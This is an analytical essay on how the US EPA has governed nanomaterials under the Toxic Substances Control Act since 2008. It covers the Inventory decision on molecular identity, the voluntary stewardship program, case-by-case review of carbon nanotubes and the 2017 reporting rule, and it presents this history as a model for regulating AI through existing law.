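# Regulating nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act as a model for governing AI through existing law

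## The chemicals law and the 2008 decision on what counts as new

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main US law on industrial chemicals. Congress passed it in 1976, decades before companies began selling materials as nanotechnology. When those materials reached the market in the 2000s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the law, applied the existing statute rather than asking Congress for a new one. Whether an old law can govern a new technology is now also a question for artificial intelligence (AI), which many people would leave to existing agencies and laws. For nanomaterials, the answer depended largely on whether a very small particle of a familiar chemical counts as a new chemical.

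### What changes at the nanoscale

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures of about 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometers wide, according to EPA's current web page, *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. A substance with structures this small can be stronger, lighter or more reactive than the same substance in bulk. *Governing Uncertainty* (Breggin and Carothers 2006) gives the example of aluminum, which is inert in a soda can but highly explosive as nanoparticles.

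Part of the reason is that smaller particles have more surface for the same mass. A cube with sides of length L has a surface of 6L² and a volume of L³, so its surface per unit of volume is 6/L. Grinding a powder from grains of 10 micrometers down to grains of 10 nanometers therefore gives the same mass a thousand times the surface, and reactions with air, water or tissue happen at the surface. Very small particles can also travel further into the body. Breggin and Carothers described a 2004 study in which inhaled nanoparticles accumulated in the nasal passages, lungs and brains of rats. In another rat study, by David Warheit of the chemical company DuPont, immune cells gathered around clumps of carbon nanotubes in the lungs, and at the highest dose the animals suffocated because the clumps blocked their airways. The suffocation is probably better evidence about clumping at high doses than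 about toxicity. Studies like these gave grounds for concern but almost no basis for estimating anyone's risk. This mattered legally because the EPA had to make findings about risk before it could use its stronger powers.

### The tools of the 1976 law

Congress wrote TSCA to regulate "chemical substances" and defined one as "any organic or inorganic substance of a particular molecular identity". It excluded drugs, food, cosmetics, medical devices, pesticides and a few other categories, nearly all of which have their own laws. TSCA can therefore cover a nanoparticle in paint but not the same nanoparticle in face cream. For cosmetics, this left a gap in the mid-2000s. In *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology*, a report for a nanotechnology project at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, J. Clarence Davies judged that US cosmetics were essentially unregulated, since their makers did not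 even have to file ingredient data with the Food and Drug Administration.

The law sorts the chemicals it covers by whether they are on the TSCA Inventory, a list of chemicals already in US commerce. A chemical on the list is "existing", and any other is "new". In the 2007 article *TSCA and Engineered Nanoscale Substances*, Bergeson, a lawyer for the chemical industry's nanotechnology panel, and Plamondon, a scientist at her firm, put the Inventory at about 83,000 chemicals. The vast majority were on sale before December 1979, and the EPA had never reviewed most of those.

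At least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical, a company must send the EPA a premanufacture notice. The notice covers the chemical's identity, production volume, uses and expected exposures, along with any safety data the company already has, but the company does not have to run tests. The EPA can extend its review. Once production starts, the chemical is added to the Inventory and becomes an existing chemical. Some chemicals are exempt from the full procedure. The most criticized exemption covers production of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, a limit that Davies thought almost all nanomaterials would fall under. Bergeson and Plamondon answered that a company still needs the EPA's approval to use the exemption, and that the agency took about a year to review one such application for a carbon nanotube. They have a point about the scrutiny, but they don't answer the objection that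 mass is a poor measure of exposure to a material whose effects may depend on its surface area.

If the EPA has too little information to evaluate a new chemical, section 5(e) allows it to restrict or prohibit the chemical until it receives more data. The agency must first find either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or that it will be produced in substantial quantities, with substantial release or exposure. In practice, the agency usually negotiates a consent order, in which the company agrees to conditions such as protective equipment or limits on distribution.

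A consent order binds only the company that signs it. The EPA can issue a significant new use rule to cover everyone else, as well as existing chemicals. The rule designates certain uses of a named chemical as new, and anyone planning such a use must notify the agency and wait, much as they would for a new chemical. Before issuing the rule, the EPA must consider four factors, including the expected volume and how much the use changes "the type or form of exposure", but it does not have to find that the chemical is dangerous.

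The remaining tools apply to existing chemicals generally. Section 4 lets the EPA require manufacturers to test a chemical, but before 2016 the agency had to write a rule to do so, and first had to make a finding about possible risk or substantial exposure much like the one in section 5(e). Under section 6, the agency can require labels, limit particular uses or ban a chemical outright. Section 8(a) lets it require companies to keep records and report on production, use and exposure. Other parts of section 8 cover safety studies, and section 8(e) requires a company that learns of a substantial risk to tell the EPA without being asked. In April 2003, DuPont used section 8(e) to report a rat study of the lung toxicity of single-walled carbon nanotubes.

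### The asbestos ruling

Section 6 gives the EPA sweeping power on paper, but its practical limits became clear when the agency tried to ban asbestos, a fiber that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. Asbestos companies and others challenged the ban, and the Fifth Circuit overturned it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

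The judges relied on the text of the statute. Courts review most environmental rules by asking whether the agency acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. In TSCA, Congress told courts to strike down a section 6 rule unless substantial evidence in the record supports it, and the Fifth Circuit considered this a more rigorous test. The court objected, for instance, that the EPA had based much of its benefits estimate on "analogous exposure" data that it disclosed only after the hearings had closed. Congress had also told the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate restriction. According to Davies, the court faulted the EPA, which had spent ten years on its analysis, for not analyzing the costs and benefits of all the other possible ways to regulate asbestos.

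Rothschild (2024) noted in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that people long considered TSCA a dead letter after this defeat. The EPA did not attempt another ban under the law as it then stood. Richard Denison, a senior scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, wrote in July 2008 that in 32 years the agency had issued section 6 rules for specific uses of only five substances, one of which, polychlorinated biphenyls, Congress had ordered it to regulate. Denison added in *EPA Nano Authority under TSCA, Part 5* that the same hurdles would apply even to requiring a label on a product containing a nanomaterial.

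Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement when it amended TSCA in 2016, and the EPA issued a new ban on chrysotile asbestos in 2024. The ban survived a challenge in the same court. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on November 19, the Fifth Circuit found that no challenger had standing to sue, so it never reached the merits. Two months earlier, the court had vacated an EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). Section 6 remains hard to use even as amended. In 2008 it was close to useless, so it mattered a great deal whether a nanomaterial counted as new.

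### Molecular identity and particle size

The EPA circulated a draft answer for comment in July 2007 and settled the question in a seven-page paper, *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances*, dated January 23, 2008. The paper starts from the statute's definition of a chemical substance as one with a particular molecular identity. A substance is therefore new if its molecular identity doesn't match any on the Inventory.

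Congress had not defined molecular identity. The EPA interpreted it as a molecule's structure and composition: which atoms it contains and how many, the types and number of bonds, how the atoms connect, and how they are arranged in space. Under this interpretation, ethane and propane are separate chemicals because they have different numbers of atoms. So are butane and isobutane, which have the same atoms connected differently, and graphite and diamond, which are both pure carbon but have different lattices.

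The EPA regarded a particle as an aggregate of molecules and reasoned that aggregation does not change the molecules' identity. It had never used particle size to distinguish substances with the same molecular identity, and it did not intend to start. A listing on the Inventory therefore covers a substance at every size, even if nobody told the agency about a nanoscale version. Likewise, once the EPA has reviewed a new substance in bulk form and the substance has been added to the Inventory, any company can introduce a nanoscale form without a premanufacture notice, unless a significant new use rule applies.

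Titanium dioxide, the common white pigment, has several crystal forms. The atoms form a tetragonal pattern in anatase and an orthorhombic one in brookite, and the EPA gave these two forms as an example of different molecular identities. Anatase ground or grown to 20 nanometers has the same lattice as bulk anatase but smaller grains. The EPA did not discuss this case by name, but its reasoning directly implies that, with anatase on the Inventory, nanoscale anatase is an existing chemical and its maker need not notify the agency before starting production.

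Carbon nanotubes, by contrast, counted as new. A nanotube is in effect a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, an arrangement found in neither graphite nor diamond. The EPA named nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) as substances that might have no larger counterpart with the same identity. Because neither had a match on the list, makers of both had to file. Their size was irrelevant, since a novel form of carbon in fist-sized lumps would also have counted as new. The agency could therefore review some nanomaterials in advance but not others, for reasons unrelated to what made people worry about them. *Comments on EPA's "Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program"* (Denison, 2007) estimated that nanoscale versions of existing chemicals, which were not subject to this review, were the majority of nanomaterials in commerce, overwhelmingly so by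 volume.

Denison's neatest objection to this reading of the law used the EPA's own example of anatase and brookite, which are both titanium dioxide but have different crystal structures. If the agency could look past the formula to a crystal's structure, Denison argued, it could also consider the crystal's size. The EPA could reply that spatial arrangement was on its list of features and size was not. That line is workable, and chemists would mostly recognize it, but the EPA's reason for it does not hold for titanium dioxide, one of the most common nanomaterials. The EPA described particles as collections of separate molecules with no chemical bonds between them, whereas a grain of anatase is a continuous bonded network.

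Environmental Defense, as the Environmental Defense Fund then called itself, also argued from the wording that identity must include more than structure, because section 8 mentions "chemical identity" and "molecular structure" separately. The definition at issue uses a third phrase, "molecular identity", which weakens this argument. The group's better evidence was that some Inventory entries refer to physical properties, such as the boiling range in the description of one petroleum naphtha. A section of the American Bar Association answered in a 2006 paper that such entries cover complex mixtures with no definite formula, unlike nanoscale anatase. Yet the EPA had been inconsistent even with simple substances. Bergeson and Plamondon pointed out that quartz and cristobalite, both silicon dioxide, have their own entries, while the agency had refused separate ones for fumed silica and silica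 gel.

The text is most fairly read as allowing either answer. Denison (2008) wrote in an April blog post, *EPA Nano Authority under TSCA, Part 1*, that the EPA had ruled that TSCA precluded it from considering anything but chemical structure. The EPA's 2008 paper is more guarded. In it, the agency based its approach on the definition and on past practice, stated that the paper was not binding, and allowed that a chemical's form might matter in judging risk. The agency's choice was defensible, but others, including the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, another federal agency, thought it should have chosen differently.

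### A new law, a better law, or the same law

Davies had started the wider argument in 2006. He had been an assistant administrator of the EPA and, as a White House staff member under Nixon, had written the original version of what became TSCA. He began his study assuming that nanotechnology needed no new statute, but by the end he leaned toward thinking it did.

Davies's best-known complaint concerned section 5(e), which he called a "Catch 22". When the EPA knows too little about a new chemical to evaluate it, it may step in only if the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which it lacks the information to show. He thought the alternative ground, large volumes and exposure, would seldom apply to nanomaterials. The law gives the EPA somewhat more room than this suggests. "May present" is a lower standard than the "presents or will present" of section 6, and the agency had met it before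 by reasoning from similar chemicals. In the 1980s it suspected that acrylates, a family of compounds used in coatings, might all cause cancer, and it put new ones under consent orders on that suspicion. Industry tests in the mid-1990s showed that it could not assume this of every new acrylate. The agency could therefore act on a poorly understood chemical when it had a better-known relative to reason from, but for a material with no such relative, Davies's complaint still largely holds.

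He also argued that TSCA regulates nanomaterials at the wrong stage, because the danger of a nanotube depends on the product it ends up in, and by then the material may have lost the molecular identity that brings it under the law. He is partly right in that the EPA's regulations exempt finished articles from various TSCA provisions, but section 6 covers articles containing a regulated chemical.

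The law Davies sketched would require manufacturers to submit a "sustainability plan" with a life-cycle analysis, test results and proposed labels, and to show that the product posed no unacceptable risk. Perhaps 80 or 90 percent of products would be exempt, to keep the work manageable. Davies acknowledged that small firms would carry a heavier burden and that "nanotechnology" was hard to define in a statute. He also saw almost no chance of passing any new regulation of commercial products in the political climate of the time. His law would not have required a review of products already on sale.

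Denison agreed with most of this diagnosis but rejected the remedy. In March 2008, Denison's *Double Standard* mocked promoters who told investors that nanotechnology was revolutionary and told regulators that it was merely incremental. But TSCA's weaknesses affected all chemicals, so the Environmental Defense Fund wanted Congress to repair TSCA and provide for nanomaterials in the process, rather than pass a law for nanomaterials alone. This position is hard to fault on the statute's text, because neither the section 6 findings nor the "least burdensome" test has anything to do with particle size, and a nano-specific law would have left both in place for all other chemicals.

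Industry counsel thought the EPA already had the powers it needed. Bergeson and Plamondon, drawing on the bar association's paper, conceded that nanoscale forms of listed chemicals might carry new risks and proposed addressing them through significant new use rules. Once such a rule is in force, the EPA has the same power to review and impose orders as it has over a new chemical. It can write one rule for a whole category, and the law allows categories based on physical properties. Even Davies granted that the wording on categories seemed broad enough. The agency already had a category of concern for poorly soluble particles small enough to inhale, which included titanium dioxide. Duvall and Wyatt made the same argument in *Using TSCA for 'Existing' Nanomaterials*, after the EPA had issued its first such rules for surface-modified silica and alumina nanoparticles.

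Denison replied that the EPA would struggle to meet the evidentiary burden with so little data. This looks overstated, because the statute only requires the agency to consider the four factors. He was right that a significant new use rule cannot cover a use already under way, so each month of delay put more products beyond the reach of such a rule. He also noted that the EPA had issued more than 1,300 of these rules alongside its reviews of new chemicals but only about 40 for existing ones, and that none of the 40 defined a new use by a physical property such as size. Bergeson and Plamondon cited a general rule for acrylates as a precedent for a broad category rule, but the EPA withdrew that rule in 1997, four years after proposing it.

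The bar association's lawyers said the two routes differed more in process than in substance. That accurately describes the EPA's powers, but the process determines whether the company or the agency must act first. The maker of a new chemical must notify the EPA and wait before starting production, while the maker of an existing one can start immediately unless the EPA has already finished a rule. To write that rule, the agency needs to know which nanomaterials companies are making and for what uses. In January 2008 it did not know, and it set out to ask them through a voluntary stewardship program.

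## Voluntary reports and case-by-case limits, 2008 to 2016

The EPA opened its voluntary Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on January 28, 2008, five days after the date on its Inventory paper. An advisory committee had proposed such a program in November 2005 as a quick way to learn which nanomaterials companies were making. The committee had also urged the EPA to start writing mandatory reporting rules at the same time, as a backstop, but the agency put that off.

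### What the EPA asked for and what it got

The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) launched a voluntary program with two parts. Under the Basic Program, companies would report what they already knew or could reasonably find out about each material, including its properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and how they handled it safely, but they did not have to run tests. The EPA offered an optional form adapted from the premanufacture notice and set a six-month target for reports. Under the In-Depth Program, a company would sponsor a representative material and agree with the EPA on a plan for producing new data, for instance by testing toxicity or monitoring exposure. Participants still had to meet their other duties under TSCA, including filing a premanufacture notice for a new chemical.

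To recruit participants, EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and gave talks at over 30 meetings, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only 16 companies and associations reported by the six-month target. By December 8, 2008, 29 had reported a total of 123 materials, and seven more had promised to report. The final count was 31 companies and 132 materials, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Nanotechnology* (2010).

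The 29 were just under 5 percent of the 615 potential respondents the EPA (2007) had estimated while planning the program. But the agency seems to have meant 615 as the size of the pool, and probably never expected most of it to respond. In the same estimate, it allowed 833 hours for a response covering every activity in the program and 24,724 hours a year for all responses together, which works out to about 30 full responses a year.

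The contents were a bigger disappointment because very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of environmental fate, meaning where a substance goes and how it changes after release. Most described a material, its uses and the precautions its maker took. Many of the materials existed only for research and development. Companies also claimed some of the information as confidential, which limited what the EPA could publish.

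Four companies joined the In-Depth Program, offering carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. Nanotubes were already among the easiest nanomaterials for the EPA to get tested, because they counted as new chemicals and the agency could require tests in a consent order. Nobody offered to test a nanoscale metal or metal oxide. Many of those were forms of existing chemicals, over which the agency had much less leverage.

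### Counting what was missing

No complete list of nanomaterials on sale existed, so the EPA built a rough one from two databases to judge how much of the market the program had missed. One was the company Nanowerk's catalog of nanomaterials for sale, and the other was the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products that their makers advertised as containing nanomaterials.

The EPA removed new chemicals and anything outside the program's scope from the Nanowerk list, then grouped entries with the same molecular identity, which left 199 existing chemicals. Many looked like research supplies made to order, so the agency counted a chemical as commercial only if the catalog listed at least five forms of it, and 55 did. A single product was enough for chemicals in the Wilson Center inventory, which gave 48 chemicals. After adding the program's own submissions and removing duplicates, the EPA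 counted about 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form.

Only 28 of the 91 appeared in the submissions. Companies had reported 13 of those only for research and development, and the other 15 as in commercial production. The EPA described the unreported share as "nearly two-thirds", although 63 out of 91 is 69 percent. If only reports of commercial production count, the unreported share rises to 84 percent. The agency also made an estimate that treated 10-nanometer and 20-nanometer particles of the same titanium dioxide as two different materials. By that count, about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported.

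These percentages are rough. The five-form threshold was a judgment call, and the databases included foreign suppliers and some products that TSCA does not cover. They also left out products whose makers did not advertise the nanomaterials inside, so the percentages could be too low or too high. Even so, correcting these errors would probably not turn 28 out of 91 into good coverage.

### Success or failure

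The EPA concluded that the program "can be considered successful". It had obtained data that it would not otherwise have had within a year, learned how companies were protecting their workers, and identified several companies that needed to file notices for carbon nanotubes or fullerenes. But the agency acknowledged that it could not tell whether participants had reported everything they made. It also inferred from the four sign-ups for the In-Depth Program that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

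The Environmental Defense Fund, in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), judged the program a failure based on the same figures. Denison, who had sat on the 2005 advisory committee, said in the group's statement that the EPA had "squandered precious time" on the program despite warnings from informed people that it would not work.

The committee had suggested in advance judging a voluntary program by criteria that included the rate of participation, the amount and quality of the information, and the adequacy of companies' safety practices. The EPA's own report listed all of these as needing further progress, so by those criteria the Environmental Defense Fund was closer to the truth. The best defense of the program is that its failure gave the EPA evidence for compulsory reporting and testing, which the agency now said it would consider,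 though much of that evidence was available before the launch. Denison had pointed out in September 2007 that a similar British scheme drew nine submissions in its first nine months.

The program was due to run until January 2010. The EPA ended it in December 2009 because of the limited response, according to *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

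### Why companies stayed out

Before the program began, Denison had explained that companies had good reason to wait for others to go first, because there was no deadline and no compulsory rule on the way. Companies that volunteered would also attract more scrutiny from the public and the government than those that did not.

The EPA responded to comments like these by adding the six-month target, but it did not start writing a rule. It announced that the early response would influence whether it used its compulsory powers. This threat was weak because it applied to the industry as a whole. A company that did not report would still escape a rule if enough others reported, and its own report would not prevent a rule if too few others did.

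Cost probably discouraged small firms from taking part. The EPA's estimates imply that a response involving every part of the program would have cost about $43,000. The Basic Program alone would have cost less, but several commenters told the agency that even the form could be a burden for smaller businesses unfamiliar with TSCA.

Some companies may also have had a legal reason not to participate. The EPA found that some manufacturers were confused about whether carbon nanotubes were new chemicals, and in October 2008 it published a notice confirming that they were. A company already selling nanotubes without a premanufacture notice would have revealed the violation by participating. These explanations are inferred from companies' incentives, and some companies may have stayed out because they had other priorities.

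### One nanotube at a time

Meanwhile, the EPA was regulating carbon nanotubes through its ordinary review of new chemicals. In one case that GAO described, a manufacturer filed premanufacture notices for a specific type of nanotube, and the EPA could not determine from them whether the material would harm people's health. It concluded that uncontrolled manufacture, use or disposal "may present an unreasonable risk". In 2008 the company and the agency agreed to consent orders that allowed production but required tests and controls on exposure and release.

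Davies had doubted that the EPA could make this finding for a material it knew little about. The agency did so here while admitting that it lacked the information to determine the health effects. The resemblance of some nanotubes to asbestos fibers may have helped.

The conditions the EPA placed on new nanoscale chemicals in those years were mostly basic industrial hygiene. Workers had to wear impervious gloves and respirators approved by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The agency also restricted uses and releases to the environment, and required tests of health and environmental effects where it saw a need. Companies filing notices for nanotubes had to supply a one-gram sample for the agency's research on rapid toxicity screening. More recent orders and rules forbid releases to surface water and direct releases to air, and they limit a material to the uses described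 in its notice, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*.

A consent order binds only the company that signs it, so once a nanotube was on the Inventory, a competitor could in principle make it without providing respirators. A significant new use rule extends the limits to everyone else. The EPA's 2008 rules for silica and alumina nanoparticles, for instance, designated as new any use without protective equipment, any use as a powder, and any use that the original notices had not described. A competitor could make the particles within those limits without notifying the EPA, but it had to notify the agency before selling them as a powder.

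The agency proposed rules of this kind for the nanotubes in November 2009, but they were still not final in March 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Nanogovernance* (2011) reported that the agency had issued two by August 2011. The conditions therefore applied to only one company for well over a year. GAO warned that other companies' nanotubes might be reaching the market without review during that time.

No company had been able to show that its nanotubes were chemically identical to another's, so the EPA treated each maker's nanotubes as a separate new chemical that needed its own notice. If companies complied, this would close most of the gap that worried GAO. The significant new use rule, which covers processors as well as makers, would then matter mainly for customers that process the nanotubes. The drawback of this approach is that the EPA has to review nanotubes one by one.

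The EPA received more than 50 premanufacture notices for nanoscale materials between January 2005 and the start of 2009, and the total had passed 90 by May 2010. By May 2025 it had received and reviewed almost 300, as Bergeson and Hutton reported from a US submission to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. These notices covered fullerenes and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals) as well as nanotubes. Six more were under review, four for multiwalled carbon nanotubes and two for graphene. The agency was also reviewing a significant new use notice for a single-walled nanotube, so at least one company had asked to go beyond the limits in a rule.

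Case-by-case reviews are the most productive part of the EPA's record on nanomaterials, but the agency often had few test results, so it relied heavily on models that predict a chemical's effects. EPA staff told the agency's Office of Inspector General that these models might not work for nanomaterials. About 20 of the first 90 or so notices were requests for exemption from the full review, on grounds such as low volume or low exposure.

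### Two audits and an abandoned rule

None of this applied to nanoscale forms of existing chemicals. In the fall of 2009 the EPA said it would reconsider its 2008 policy, and it later announced a general significant new use rule to cover these forms. Companies would have to notify the agency at least 90 days before making a nanoscale version of a listed chemical, unless someone was already making it. Industry lawyers had recommended much the same approach in 2007. EPA officials told GAO that the rule would let them regulate these materials as they did new chemicals.

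The exception for existing production was the weak point, because the EPA still did not know what companies were already making. It planned to find out from several sources, including the stewardship program, which the agency estimated had missed 90 percent of the materials on the market. People GAO interviewed also warned that many uses were no longer new.

GAO found in May 2010 that the EPA had regulated some nanomaterials but not others, and that products might be entering the market without review. It recommended that the agency complete the general rule, along with its plans for compulsory reporting and for testing 15 to 20 nanomaterials. GAO also suggested changing the EPA's regular survey of chemical production, which covered only chemicals that a company made in quantities above 25,000 pounds, a threshold few nanomaterials were likely to reach. The EPA agreed with all the recommendations.

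In December 2011, the EPA Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had the legal authority to regulate nanomaterials but lacked the information and internal processes to do so effectively. The office responsible for chemicals and pesticides had the equivalent of about five full-time staff working on nanomaterials. An official estimated that a traditional toxicity study cost about $10 million over five years. The EPA's entire nanotechnology research budget for 2010 was roughly $18 million, less than the cost of two such studies. Offices shared information through personal contacts, and a coordinating group set up in 2007 had disbanded after a few meetings.

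The draft of this audit was titled "EPA Cannot Effectively Assess or Manage Nanomaterial Risks". The EPA objected that the title falsely implied it lacked authority, and the auditors adopted the milder wording it proposed. The objection was fair as a matter of law. But the audit's main finding was that the needed information did not exist, and its only recommendation, a formal process for sharing information among offices, would do little to produce it.

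By then the general rule had already stalled. On November 19, 2010, the EPA had sent its draft to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major rules before agencies publish them, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010). The EPA received comments on May 18 and June 13, 2011, answered each set in about a week, and sent a further reply on July 21. In June 2014 the White House office and other agencies were still reviewing the draft. The EPA eventually merged it with the planned reporting rule and took no further action on requiring notice of new uses. GAO closed its recommendation as "Not Implemented".

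EPA officials' only explanation to GAO was that they were concentrating on the reporting rule. Judging by the dates, the general rule seems to have stalled during White House review, since the EPA had answered its reviewers promptly. The delay also steadily reduced what the general rule could cover. A reporting rule could at least cover products already on sale, and by May 2016 the EPA was trying to finish that rule.

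## The 2017 reporting rule and what it has produced

The EPA proposed compulsory reporting on April 6, 2015, held a public meeting that June, and published the final rule on January 12, 2017, nine years after it had opened the voluntary program. The rule was due to take effect on May 12, 2017, but on that day the agency postponed it to August 14. The EPA issued the rule under section 8(a) of TSCA, so it did not have to find that nanomaterials were dangerous. It stated in the rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), that it was not assuming they were.

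### Which materials the rule covers

The rule applies to companies that make, import or process nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the TSCA Inventory. Processing means preparing a chemical for sale after its manufacture, for instance by mixing it into paint. The material must be a solid with particles of 1 to 100 nanometers in at least one dimension. It must have "unique and novel properties", which the EPA defined as properties that depend on size and are a reason for making the material that small. The agency's example was gold, which can look red or purple at the nanoscale.

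The rule does not cover a material if less than 1 percent of its weight is in that size range. The EPA took this figure from workplace rules on hazard labeling, and it measured by weight because most companies do. Measuring by weight can exempt a material even when nearly all its particles are nanoparticles. One grain 10 micrometers across weighs as much as 125 million particles of the same substance 20 nanometers across. A powder with 0.9 percent of its weight in these nanoparticles and the rest in the larger grains would contain over a million nanoparticles for every grain, and its maker would not have to report it. Nanoparticles also tend to clump, and the EPA does not count a clump larger than 100 nanometers even if the particles inside it are smaller.

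The rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million, small quantities for research, impurities, and nanomaterials that a company handles as part of a finished article. It also excludes films formed on a surface, substances that dissolve completely into ions in water, and biological materials such as DNA and proteins. A company that has filed a new-chemical notice for a nanomaterial since 2005 does not have to report that nanomaterial again unless the company makes a different form of it.

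According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, everyone else reports once on each form of a material, regardless of production volume. The report covers the material's identity, volume, manufacture, uses, exposures and releases, along with any existing health and environmental data. Companies have to supply only what is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them and do not have to run tests.

### A metal oxide with a new coating

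The rule calls each version of a material that needs its own report a "discrete form". A different coating or engineered shape, such as rods in place of spheres, makes a new discrete form. A change in size does so only if the company altered its process to produce the change and the mean particle size moved by more than seven times the standard deviation of its measurements. At least one of four other properties, such as specific surface area or surface reactivity, must also have moved by more than seven of its own standard deviations. The EPA set these high thresholds so that ordinary variation between batches would not require new reports.

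Suppose a company with $50 million in sales makes zinc oxide, a listed chemical, as 20-nanometer particles coated with silica. It sells them for use in clear varnish because particles this small absorb ultraviolet light without turning the varnish white. The company chose the size for that property, so the material is reportable. If the company made any of it in the three years before August 14, 2017, its report was due by August 14, 2018.

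On March 1 of a later year, the company decides to change the coating to alumina and start production on May 1. The zinc oxide inside is the same, but the new coating makes a new discrete form. The rule normally requires a report 135 days before production. Because the company decided only 61 days before production, it has 30 days from its decision, until March 31, to report. It can start production on May 1 even if nobody at the EPA has read the report, and if it has no toxicity data on the alumina-coated particles, it does not have to generate any. If the company had instead enlarged the particles from 20 to 26 nanometers, with a standard deviation of 1 nanometer, it would not have had to report, because the mean would have moved by only six standard deviations.

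### Industry's objections

Several commenters argued that TSCA covers chemical substances, not particular sizes or forms of them. The EPA had reasoned similarly in 2008, when it decided that size does not make a chemical new. The EPA answered the commenters that section 8(a) lets it require any report it "may reasonably require", including reports on different forms of a chemical. This seems right, because the EPA can reasonably ask about particle size even if size does not determine whether a chemical is new.

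Many commenters objected that the 135-day notice amounted to new-chemical review. The EPA replied that the 135 days were not a review period, and it reworded the rule to make clear that companies could start production without waiting. Supporters of the notice had wanted it to give the agency time to act before production began. The EPA kept the early report but gave up any power to delay production while it read the report.

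Processors complained that they often do not know the particle size of what they buy. The EPA told them to ask their suppliers. If the supplier indicates that the material is not reportable, or the processor has no other reasonable way to find out, the processor does not have to test it.

The EPA's proposed rule exempted zinc oxide and nanoclays because the agency considered them well characterized. Commenters requested similar exemptions for carbon black, silica, titanium dioxide, nanosilver and nanocellulose, and asked what criteria the agency had used. The EPA then decided that it "had given too much weight" to the available data on zinc oxide and nanoclays, which did not cover every form of those materials. It refused the new exemptions and withdrew the two it had proposed.

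### Ninety notifications

By May 2025 the EPA had received 90 notifications under the rule, according to OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of reports from governments and other delegations. Most were for metals or metal oxides. Only one, for a multiwalled carbon nanotube, had arrived in the preceding year. The total had already reached 78 by May 2021, as the legal news site JD Supra reported at the time.

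In January 2017, the EPA (2017) used its economic analysis of the rule to forecast 3,129 reports in the first three years, with 943 coming from 165 manufacturers and 2,186 from processors sending one each. The 90 notifications received over almost eight years are less than 3 percent of that forecast. Missing reports from processors cannot explain the whole shortfall, because even if manufacturers had sent all 90, that would be less than a tenth of the number expected from them.

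The EPA's counts do not quite agree. In its 2024 request to renew the reporting form, *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, the agency counted 27 reports between September 2020 and August 2023, from a pool of 37 companies that had reported since 2017. The OECD totals rose by only about ten over nearly the same period, perhaps because one series is of reports and the other is of materials. Even if the total were three times 90, it would be less than a tenth of the forecast.

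The US entry to the OECD attributes this to the rule's exemptions for nanomaterials already reported as new chemicals and for those without unique or novel properties. But the EPA knew about both exemptions when it made the forecast. It first estimated how many US companies worked with nanomaterials, then calculated how many of them would be subject to the rule. The exemption for new chemicals also looks too small to matter much, since the agency had identified only about 180 such materials by then.

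The test for novel properties could explain more. Each company judges for itself whether a size-dependent property is a reason for making its product, and if it decides the answer is no, it sends the EPA nothing. The agency therefore can't tell a company that correctly concluded it was exempt from one that had never heard of the rule.

The forecast was also shaky. It relied on two market studies and a company directory from 2007 to 2009, and it changed a lot between drafts. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the EPA expected in its 2015 proposal that about 300 companies would each report around five materials in the first year, or roughly 1,500 reports. The final version predicted 2,559 for the first year, even though the EPA had by then exempted more companies by raising the sales limit from $4 million to $11 million. So the 3 percent is not a compliance rate. Still, 90 is only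 6 percent of the lower forecast, and the exemptions the EPA had already considered probably don't explain the whole gap. Some companies have probably failed to report, but no public information shows how many.

The 90 notifications also can't be equated with the 91 existing chemicals that the EPA thought, in 2009, companies were selling in nanoscale form, because each notification concerns a particular form and several can cover the same chemical. Seven of the notifications received in the year to June 2022 were for materials based on amorphous silica, according to JD Supra's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments*.

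In its 2024 request, the EPA cut its forecast from 285 reports a year to nine. Its latest request, *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping Under Section 8*, keeps the forecast at nine. It also describes the market as having thousands of products containing nanoscale materials, up from "hundreds" previously.

### What the EPA has done with the reports

When a US agency asks to renew a reporting form, it must state how it has used the information. In 2024 the EPA instead listed things it will or could do, such as assessing risks or improving labels. It repeated this answer almost word for word in its latest request. Neither document names a restriction, a test requirement or a risk evaluation that followed from a report. The agency's web page, updated in August 2025, still describes the decision on further action as yet to be made. EPA staff may well have consulted the reports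 when reviewing similar new chemicals, but the agency has not pointed to any regulatory action based on them.

The EPA can blame this on weak legal powers less easily than it could have in 2008, because the amendments that Congress passed in June 2016 let it require tests by order instead of by rule. The agency can also order tests that it needs to review a new chemical or carry out a risk evaluation, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It could use a report on a nanoscale metal oxide as the starting point for such an order.

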